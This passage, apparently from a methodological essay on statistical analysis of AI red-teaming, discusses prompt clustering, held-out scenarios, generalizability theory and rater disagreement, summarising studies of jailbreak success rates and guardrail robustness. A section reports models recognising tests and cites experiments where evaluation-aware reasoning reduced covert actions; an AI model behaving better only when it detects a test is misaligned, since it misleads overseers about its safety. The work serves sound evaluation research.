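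Benchmarks mostly measure how models handle known attacks, which is easier than measuring how they handle new ones. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* defines a "resilience gap" as the drop in the share of safe responses when evaluators apply widely known attacks. A small gap suggests that copying those attacks would gain people little, but it is weak evidence that a model would resist a new attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats resistance to known attacks and resistance to new ones as separate problems. Fomin's experiments concern prompts from unfamiliar sources, whereas Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that adaptive attackers could get past twelve recent defences.

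### The average and the next prompt

Even for a new prompt from the same source, the usual interval may not be the one that readers want. Suppose a mixed model estimates that the log-odds of success have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The typical prompt then succeeds 4.7% of the time. The average over all prompts is about 13%, because the most effective prompts pull it up. For a single new prompt, the 95% range is:

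**−3 ± 1.96 × 2 = −6.92 to 0.92 on the logit scale, or 0.1% to 72%**

If the red team sent 200 such prompts five times each, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 10% to 16%. With 2,000 prompts, it would narrow to about 12% to 14%. The range for a new prompt would still be 0.1% to 72%, because it reflects how much prompts differ from one another. (It would be slightly wider if it allowed for uncertainty about the mean and standard deviation.)

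The average success rate of 13% describes few of these prompts well. About 70% of them succeed less often than that, and the 7% that succeed more than half of the time account for over a third of all successes. A company needs the average to estimate how many of a million varied attacks will succeed. If it has just heard about one new jailbreak, it needs the range for a single prompt, which is so wide that the company should test the jailbreak instead. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimating a benchmark score from predicting future behaviour, and calls prediction the more demanding claim.

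### How red-teaming breaks exchangeability

These calculations assume that the tested prompts resemble the untested ones, which is unlikely because red teams write prompts to succeed and refine the promising ones. Their final prompts are probably more effective than their first drafts. The bias can also favour one model. If the team developed its prompts against model A and then sent them to both models, B would tend to look safer than it is. A random effect for prompts can't correct this, because the table doesn't record which model each prompt was written for.

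Red teams also copy existing prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity between prompts in two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had less duplication, at 16% on the looser threshold. Several later benchmarks started from these two sets, so a laboratory that tests on a second benchmark may not be getting an independent sample of prompts.

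Some test prompts are chosen because they made an earlier model misbehave. OpenAI's reports on its models, for example, include results on "Challenging Prompts", which come from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether these results predicted what happened after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the results predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance.

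Their alternative was to sample recent conversations at random and have the new model write the next reply. This method got the direction right 92% of the time on the same categories. Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the first set was probably such a poor guide because it was selected for failures. But when Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, their method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

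Developers may also train models on prompts that later appear in a test. One method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trains models on 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from the XSTest benchmark, and the evaluation uses the same prompts to measure how often the models refuse unnecessarily. The paper discloses this overlap and also reports results on other benchmarks. Without such disclosure, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a model had learned a general rule or memorised the test.

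When prompts are written to succeed, the measured success rate is higher than the rate for ordinary attempts. Training a model to refuse those prompts lowers the measured rate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

Copying is the easiest of these problems to correct, because a copy resembles its original. The clustering method of Llewellyn and colleagues works as follows:

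1. A language-embedding model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The statistical model draws a number of clusters from a prior that expects about half as many clusters as prompts.
3. An algorithm merges the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain.
4. All prompts in a cluster get the same success probability, which has a uniform prior.
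5. The overall success rate is the plain average of the cluster rates, so ten near-copies count as much as one original prompt.
6. The model repeats steps 2 to 5 many times and gives more weight to the groupings that fit the results better.

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The attacks were meant to make a model print terminal control codes, drift into other text while repeating a word, obey an instruction hidden in a translation task, or recommend software packages that don't exist. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. The method's average error in predicting held-out results was between 4% and 73% lower than that of methods that ignored the clusters. Mamba had both the largest reduction, on the control codes, and the smallest, on the translation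 task.

The correction can change a comparison between models. On the control codes, the ordinary success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Clustering the prompts by embedding changed these to 26% and 24%. Grouping them by hand gave 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The differences arise partly because each grouping weights the same prompts differently, so a red team that uses this method also changes its estimand.

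Llewellyn and colleagues split each hand-labelled cluster between the training and test data, so most held-out prompts closely resembled prompts in the training data. The reported error reductions therefore apply to new prompts for scenarios the model was already trained on. Their intervals also cover only the clusters in the test. For Mamba on the control codes, the interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, although accounting for dependence normally widens an interval. To cover new clusters, the model would have to treat the cluster rates as draws from a distribution, as the hierarchical models described earlier do.

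Grouping prompts by meaning works only if similar wording implies similar vulnerability. The Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* describes a direct test of this. The researchers took a published scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information, wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, and sent each version to several models 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 assisted with the trade in more than 85% of runs with the original wording, but in only 1% with shorter versions. The researchers suspect that publishing the prompt made the original wording more effective, but they don't know why.

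A single success rate for the whole cluster would therefore be right for Claude Sonnet 4 and badly wrong for Llama 3.3. Golchin and Wetter found that all ten models in their study became much less safe when requests were reworded with the same aim, even though they argue that one refusal is enough to judge a model on a whole group of near-copies. It seems better to use clusters as a scenario term and keep a separate effect for each prompt, so that we can estimate from the data how much prompts within a cluster differ.

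### Leaving out whole scenarios

An analyst can test generalisation with existing data by hiding part of it, fitting the statistical model to the rest and predicting the hidden part. Hiding random prompts tests only predictions for new prompts from old scenarios, because most of the hidden prompts share a scenario with prompts that remain. To test predictions for new scenarios, the analyst has to hide all the prompts from some scenarios.

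Fomin's experiments show how much the choice of held-out data can matter. Fomin trained classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier's AUC was 0.996 when random prompts were held out but 0.912 when each whole dataset was held out in turn, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time.

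These classifiers label prompts rather than predict attack success, but predictions of success could benefit from the same shortcut. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, studied a problem closer to the red team's. They predicted whether a language model would answer a new question correctly, using the question's embedding and several estimates of the model's abilities. Their data covered 11 scenarios from ordinary benchmarks.

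Shang and colleagues' method made good predictions within a scenario. When they trained it on one scenario and tested it on another, it hardly predicted which questions a given model would get right, and the AUCs were much closer to 0.5, the level of chance. The reported AUCs were 90th percentiles, so the AUCs for most models were even lower. Predictions of which models would do best on a given question carried over better, at least between some pairs of scenarios. If the same is true of attacks, a red team can be more confident in its ranking of models than in its list of the most dangerous prompts.

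The analyst should also check predictive coverage, meaning how often the intervals contain the hidden results. With 20 scenarios, the analyst can hide each in turn and see whether its observed success rate falls inside the 95% interval predicted for a new scenario. The interval for the average would be far too narrow for this. A correct model should miss about once in 20. If the misses are roughly independent, four or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so they would be good evidence that the model understates the spread. Two misses would show very little, so this check can detect only large errors.

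### Fresh prompts from another source

Hidden scenarios still come from the same red team, so the laboratory also needs a second team to write prompts from the same instructions. In the running example, if the second team also wrote 20 scenarios, the two teams' success rates against model A would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Two teams provide only one comparison, so the laboratory would need more teams to estimate how much teams vary.

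Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which check prompts before they reach a chatbot, on both public and newly written prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some models had seen the public prompts in training.

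That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate it from other differences between the two sets of prompts. The new set had only 145 prompts, and many used professional or academic framings designed to be hard to detect. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that was good at letting harmless prompts through had an advantage on the public set. The large difference between the two guardrails is more informative because both were tested on the same prompts.

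Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated new harmful requests from records of real incidents involving AI. They compared the share of safe responses with scores on an existing leaderboard. These are six of their results:

| Model | Existing tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% |
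| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

The results show that a model scoring above 90% on the existing tests could be anywhere from nearly perfectly safe to failing on almost half of a harder set of prompts. The drops in score don't show that the old scores exaggerated safety against typical attacks, because Deniz and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult and that gave different results across a panel of other models. That panel included older Llama models, which may have put Llama 3.3 at a disadvantage.

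The rankings are more useful, because selecting hard prompts needn't change the order of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.02, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the old score combined tests of whether a model refuses with tests of whether its output contains harmful language, and using only the refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.67. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from comparing scores that measured different things.

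Even 0.67 leaves substantial disagreement. The models ranked almost identically on three separately generated sets of new prompts, with an average correlation of about 0.93. Rankings therefore varied much less within the new source than between the new and old sources. An evaluator with several sets from a single source would have been too confident about how the models would rank on prompts from another source.

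### Another way of using the model

Evaluators usually send prompts through an API, an interface for programs, while most of the public uses a chat window. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compares the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, with and without web search. The researchers sent 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench, three times under each of the four conditions, for 4,812 responses. These are the shares of correct answers:

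| Benchmark | API, no search | Chat, no search | API, search | Chat, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API did better than the chat window without search but worse with it. Without search, the odds of a correct answer in the chat window were 0.53 times those through the API (95% interval 0.30 to 0.92). With search, they were 2.15 times as high (1.29 to 3.59). An evaluator who tested only one search setting and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong about which did better.

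Part of the variation is chance. Without search, two answers to the same SafetyBench question disagreed 4.3% of the time when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the chat window, and 10.3% when one came from each. The study shows that the setting can matter even when the questions are identical, but it covers one model and no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much an attack success rate would change.

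Williams and colleagues found that the setting had a much larger effect. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The true rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. If the environments had matched, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the prompts came from conversations with an earlier model.

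### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, relying largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Even without being asked, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples on alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

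A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced models' covert actions, and removing this reasoning increased them. In those cases, the models looked safer in the test than they would be if they didn't recognise it.

The evidence is less clear for harmful requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better under evaluation. But telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Perhaps the models became more cautious whenever a prompt emphasised that their response mattered.

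A mixed model can't correct for a language model's recognition of tests if all the data come from recognisable tests, because there is no other condition to compare them with. Writing more scenarios in the same style would only narrow the interval around a misleading rate. The laboratory has to collect some data under realistic conditions. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

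*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the simpler approach of comparing how often the model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak evaluation, where the model sometimes mentioned that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The report suggests that this may be good for safety. That is reasonable, because a model can also detect attacks in real use. It would be a problem if a model refused because it detected the test but would comply with the same attack from a real user.

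### Whether an imagined population is better than none

Exchangeability can fail in many ways, which might be a reason never to report an interval for a wider population of prompts. MLCommons is unusually frank about the difficulty. It describes the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark as a selection from "an infinite space of possible prompts" and acknowledges that they were written by experts rather than real users. A sceptic could object that nobody can sample from an infinite space, so an interval for it only looks scientific.

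Defenders can reply that readers will generalise from the results anyway, and that if the laboratory names a population, even an imagined one, readers can at least see its assumptions and disagree with them.

I find this reply convincing only when the description is specific enough for someone else to write prompts that fit it.

If the unseen prompts are defined as "English prompts that professional red-teamers would write in a week for these 20 harmful aims, sent once through the API", a second team could follow the same instructions and see whether its success rate falls within the predicted range. "Attacks in general" is too vague for this check. With the specific definition, the interval is a forecast that can turn out to be wrong, like those that Williams and colleagues checked against real use.

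Benchmark designers can build in part of this check. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons divided them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. If the division was random, the two sets are exchangeable, and a model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. Leaving out one supplier at a time would also show how much the results depend on who wrote the prompts. A laboratory with one red team and no usable description of the population its prompts came from should limit its claim to the prompts it tested.

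## How much of the variation comes from prompts, models, instructions and chance

The variance components in the running example are invented, and every standard error calculated from them depends on their values, so a real red team has to estimate its own. Educational researchers worked out how to do this long ago for exam marks. These have the same structure as red-teaming labels, because the same students answer the same questions and the same examiners mark the answers.

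### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits measurement error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Older theories of testing had a single error term. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and many evaluators of language models now use the methods in Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook.

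The analyst first identifies the object of measurement, the thing the scores are meant to tell apart. In an exam, it is the student. In the comparison of A and B, it is the model, so scenarios, prompts, raters and repeated responses are all sources of error. A red team looking for its most effective prompts would make prompts the object and would want the variance between them to be large. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) notes that earlier applications of this kind of analysis to language models took the test item as the object. The results of those applications show how consistently a pipeline labels items, but not how well a benchmark separates systems.

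A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components from crossed data. A decision study, or D study, then divides each component by the number of scenarios, prompts, responses or raters in a proposed test to predict the test's precision. The earlier formula for the variance of the 3-point difference is a small D study.

The traditional method infers variance components from differences between averages, and it can produce negative estimates. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, follows Cronbach and Brennan in setting these to zero. A reported zero may therefore mean only that the data were too noisy to detect the component. A technical fault can also hide the variation due to chance. Anand had language-model judges score every response three times, but the service that relayed the requests initially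 returned a stored copy of an earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

### Ranking models and judging one against a limit

Effects that all the models share cancel in a ranking, so only the errors that differ between models matter. For model A or B, their variance is half the variance of the difference, for new scenarios and new raters:

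**relative error = variance of the difference / 2 = 0.00034**

A laboratory that wants to know whether one model's rate is below some limit has to count the shared effects too:

**absolute error = relative error + scenario/20 + prompt/200 + rater/3 = 0.00107**

Each error variance has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², is for rankings, and the index of dependability, written Φ, is for levels:

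**Eρ² = variance between models / (variance between models + relative error)**

**Φ = variance between models / (variance between models + absolute error)**

Two models are too few to estimate the variance between models. Suppose the laboratory knows from earlier tests that its models' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (a variance of 0.0009). Eρ² is then 0.73 and Φ is 0.46. Evaluators often ask for at least 0.8, so this test is mediocre for ranking models and poor for measuring their rates.

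A release decision usually depends on a model's absolute attack success rate. If the laboratory's rule is that no more than 10% of attacks may succeed, B passes with 9% and A fails with 12%. But the absolute standard error is 3.3 points, so the 95% interval is about 3% to 15% for B and 6% to 18% for A. Even if we were certain that B is safer than A, both models or neither could be under the limit. The shared effects count as errors unless the rule refers to these exact prompts and raters.

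Both coefficients also depend on how much the tested models differ, so they can be misleading. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a coefficient of this kind reached only 0.60 for a dimension called safety calibration, even though the raters agreed well enough. The coefficient was low because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, which left little variation between them.

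The coefficient is very imprecise when few models are compared. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Dropping one benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, which suggests that a model's position depended heavily on the benchmark used.

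Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error of a difference between two models. It doesn't include the variance between models, which had an uncertainty of more than 100% in Anand's data. The uncertainty in the minimum detectable difference was about 7% either way. In the running example, the minimum detectable difference is the 5.1 points already calculated for new scenarios and new raters, and readers can compare it directly with the observed difference of 3 points.

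### Planning the next test

The red team can now compare designs before paying for any of them. All the standard errors below apply to new scenarios and new raters:

| Design | Labels per model | Standard error of the difference (points) | Standard error of one model's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20 scenarios of 10 prompts, 5 responses, 3 raters | 3,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Ten responses per prompt | 6,000 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
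| Six raters, all labelling everything | 6,000 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 40 scenarios of 5 prompts | 3,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 40 scenarios of 5 prompts, six raters, three per response | 3,000 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Doubling the responses has almost no effect. Spreading the same 200 prompts over 40 scenarios has a larger effect and needs no extra labels. The last design also adds three raters but divides the labeling evenly, so each rater labels half of the responses.

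None of these designs would reliably detect a true difference of 3 points. To have nearly an 80% chance of detecting it, the red team would need about 200 scenarios with 5 prompts each, 2 responses per prompt, and 20 raters, with 3 assigned to each response. That is 6,000 labels per model, only twice the original number, but the team would have to think of 180 more harmful aims.

With three raters, adding scenarios can't reduce the standard error of the difference below 1.4 points, because the model-by-rater variance is still divided by three. Anand derives the same limit for benchmarks that use language-model judges. With one judge, Eρ² approaches the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the system-by-judge variance as the number of questions grows. Anand tested 42 combinations of model and prompt setting with nine judges, who scored each answer from 0 to 5. For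 questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, the limit of Eρ² was 0.60.

In other cases, the wording around the test items limits reliability more than the number of items does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a measurement taken from models' internal activity, using 36 different wordings ("wrappers") around the items. Eρ² was 0.018 with one wrapper and one sample of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

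### The instructions given to the red team

The running example has no component for the red team's instructions, because we can't estimate how much instructions matter from a test that uses only one set. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions while keeping the attacker the same.

Five instruction templates came from real red-teaming exercises by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three risk domains (autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) and three levels of detail, from the domain alone to one specific harm, which produced 45 instruction sets. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with an established automated method. The targets were five open-weight models. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the responses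 from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of 22,500 planned attacks, 20,812 produced valid data.

These are the attack success rates, as shares of attacks:

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, by subtype, or by a specific case | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
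| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues then fitted a GLMM:

**logit P(success) = detail + examples + definitions + length + risk domain + template + target model**

The first four terms are fixed and the last three are random. All four fixed effects were statistically significant, and length was by far the strongest. On the logit scale, the estimated variances of the random effects were 0.074 for target model, 0.046 for risk domain and 0.021 for template. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.31 for target model and 1.24 for risk domain. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of model, and that instruction choices overall account for nearly as much variation as the target model.

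The number of levels is too small to support that ranking. Suppose the effects are normally distributed and the many attacks per level make other noise negligible. The rough 95% intervals are then:

| Source | Levels | Estimated variance | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 0.03 to 0.6 |
| Risk domain | 3 | 0.046 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| Template | 5 | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.8 |

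The variance for target models is 1.6 times the variance for domains. With five target models and three domains, the ratio would have to be nearly 40 to show a difference at the usual 5% level.

The interval for templates is wider than the one for target models, although there are five of each, because two of the fixed terms explain some of the differences between templates. These terms record whether an instruction set has examples and whether it has definitions, and the template determines both. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the random-effect estimate for templates, 0.021, covers only the differences that the fixed terms leave unexplained.

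They also compare how much the model's predictions vary. The variance of the predictions is 0.243 with the random effects for template and domain, and 0.293 with the random effect for target model. Both figures include 0.228 from the fixed effects, so template and domain add only 0.015, and the target adds 0.065. But all of the 0.228 comes from properties of the instructions, so on this measure the instructions explain several times as much as the choice among these five targets. The published comparison arguably understates how much the instructions matter in this experiment.

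Feffer and colleagues then added a sixth target, an unnamed proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack, and the variance for target model rose from 0.074 to 3.035. If one model fails on 15% of attacks, a model one standard deviation more vulnerable would fail on 19% under the original variance and 50% under the new one. The claim that instructions matter about as much as models holds, at best, for models that are about equally easy to attack.

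Using a frontier model as the attacker also raised the template variance, from 0.021 to 0.207. Examples and definitions were then no longer significant, with p-values of 0.083 and 0.182. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to overlap between these terms and the template effect. When they removed the template effect, both terms became significant at p < 0.001. This seems to me the wrong remedy, because only five templates provide information about examples and definitions, however many thousands of attacks the team runs. Without the template effect, the analysis counts each attack as separate evidence, which is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, with templates in place of words.

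The problem is milder for length, which varies across 45 instruction sets. Still, the GLMM has no term for the set, so it counts 100 attacks written from one set as 100 independent observations. When Feffer and colleagues analysed the frontier target alone, length had no clear effect (p = 0.33).

The effect of detail also differed between domains, and the GLMM has no interaction term to represent this. For autonomy harm, success fell from 19.2% with a broad description to 15.3% with a specific case. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with a broad description to 16.0% with a subtype, then rose to 22.7% with a specific case. Each domain had only one specific case. The one for autonomy harm was reproducing a long passage from a novel, so that result may reflect how models handle copyright more than how they respond to detailed instructions.

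Attacks from templates with examples still succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than the others, more than twice the difference between A and B. This matters when comparing red-teaming results, because two laboratories with different instructions could easily get different success rates for the same model, whether the examples caused the difference or the templates differed in some other way.

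### Published shares for items, models and repeated answers

Other studies have measured sources of variation in tests that resemble red-teaming, some more closely than others. Messing analysed safety verdicts on 141 responses from four models to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate. Three judges labelled every response, using five versions of the judging instructions and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, and differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions.

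Messing's decision study found that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge with one version. Running every combination and all eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

The results were very different on MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. Messing used 200 questions, four wordings of the prompt, three models and eight repeats at each of three temperature settings. Differences between questions within a subject category made up 72.2% of the variance in the average score, while the three terms involving wording together made up only 2.7%.

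Wording plays a much larger role in creative tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They sent each model ten prompts, 100 times each, ranging from a baseline with spelling errors to an instruction to adopt a creative persona. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas. The model explained 40.9% of the variance in originality, the prompt 36.4%, and the interaction between them 12.1%. The remaining 10.6% was variation among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4.2% of the variance, and repeated answers accounted for 33.7%.

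Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variation in originality. They calculated it by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it reflects chance variation in the answers but not the choice of ten prompts and 12 models. The interval for a variance estimated from ten prompts runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it, so ten other prompts could give a very different share.

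An average score can completely hide how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions that both averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, had more consistent answers and more varied questions than "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid.

NIST's announcement doesn't give the variances, but invented ones show why the difference matters for planning. A yes-or-no score with an average of 83% has a variance of about 0.14. Suppose that differences between questions account for 80% of this variance on the tables task and 20% on the fallacies task. With 100 questions asked once each, one model's score has a standard error of 3.8 points on either task. Asking every question ten times would reduce it to 3.4 points for the tables and 2.0 for the fallacies. Similarly, repeating attacks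 is worthwhile only if the same prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) divided up the variation in errors rather than in scores. They had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, so switching models or rewording the prompt would have done little to reduce it.

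### Why these shares cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average such results into a rule, for example that prompts cause a third of the variation. The main obstacle is that the percentages have different denominators:

| Data | Largest shares | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Judge 43.8%, items within a category 20.8% | Variance of the average over the whole test |
| Messing, MMLU | Questions within a category 72.2%, question-by-model 10.5% | Variance of the average over the whole test |
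| Haase and colleagues, originality | Model 40.9%, prompt 36.4% | Variance of the average over the ideas in one answer |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Model 51.3%, repeated answers 33.7% | Variance of the count in one answer |
| Hardy and Kim, lesson ratings | Model and prompt together 15% | Variance of the squared error in one rating |

Messing calculated the shares after dividing each variance component by the number of levels in the test, so the share for repeated answers is almost zero, even though individual answers vary a lot. In Haase and colleagues' data, an answer contained about 48 ideas on average. Averaging the originality scores of those ideas removes much of the chance variation between them, which may partly explain why repeated answers accounted for a larger share of the variation in the number of ideas than in originality.

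"Prompt" and "item" also mean different things in different studies. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, an item is a prompt paired with one model's response, so the item component absorbs differences between the tested models. The prompts Messing varied in that analysis were instructions to the judge. In Haase and colleagues' study, all ten prompts requested the same task, whereas a red team's prompts may have 20 different aims.

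Each source's share of the variation also depends on the scale used. A GLMM with a logit link assigns a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, to chance in each yes-or-no outcome. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this figure to convert a variance on the logit scale into a share of the total. By the same method, with the fixed effects counted in the total, Feffer and colleagues' variance of 0.074 for the target model is about 2% of the variation. A linear model of the same yes-or-no data would generally give a different percentage. Rescaling the scores before the analysis can remove a component altogether. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), standardising the scores within each measuring instrument necessarily reduced the variance between models to zero.

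Even with a common scale, each share depends on which levels the researchers included. Including Feffer and colleagues' sixth target would raise the model's share from about 2% to about 46% if the other components stayed the same. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. Anand found that differences between systems accounted for about 4% to 19% of the variance in scores, depending on the set of questions. Among ten current frontier models, the share was 1.9% to 4.2% on three of the four sets.

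The scoring method can have a similar effect. Using the same MT-Bench questions, systems and judges, Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 scale with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. The share of variation due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%.

When an analyst leaves a component out of the model, its variance is counted in the other components. If the red team in the running example omitted the model-by-prompt interaction, a little under half of its variance would be added to the prompt component, and most of the rest would look like chance. A reader would then overestimate both how much the prompts differ in general and how much repeated responses could help. Messing's model has no term for a judge being harder on one tested model than on another, and Feffer and colleagues include no interactions, so a missing entry for either study isn't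 evidence that the effect is small.

Published decompositions can still help a laboratory choose which components to measure, or provide a wide prior for them. To estimate their sizes, the laboratory needs a pilot study with its own kinds of attack and models about as safe as the ones it will compare. The pilot can be small. In one of Messing's applications, a pilot one-eighth the size of the full run led to the same broad recommendations about where to focus effort.

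## Whether disagreement between raters is error

In the running example, the variance formula treats raters as a source of error, so hiring more of them brings the average closer to the true rating. This assumes that a true rating exists. In one conversation from DICES, a public dataset of safety ratings, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of 104 US raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

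### Two readings of a split vote

On what we can call the error view, the reply either is or isn't unsafe, and each rater reports this fact with some error. Some raters are also stricter than others across the board. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the rest. In a hierarchical model, the error view needs only a random intercept for each rater:

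**logit P(unsafe) = conversation + rater**

The rater term absorbs severity, and the conversation term estimates how a rater of average severity would respond.

On the opinion view, people differ about what is unsafe, and an average hides that. The model then needs terms for groups of raters:

**logit P(unsafe) = conversation + rater + group + group-by-conversation**

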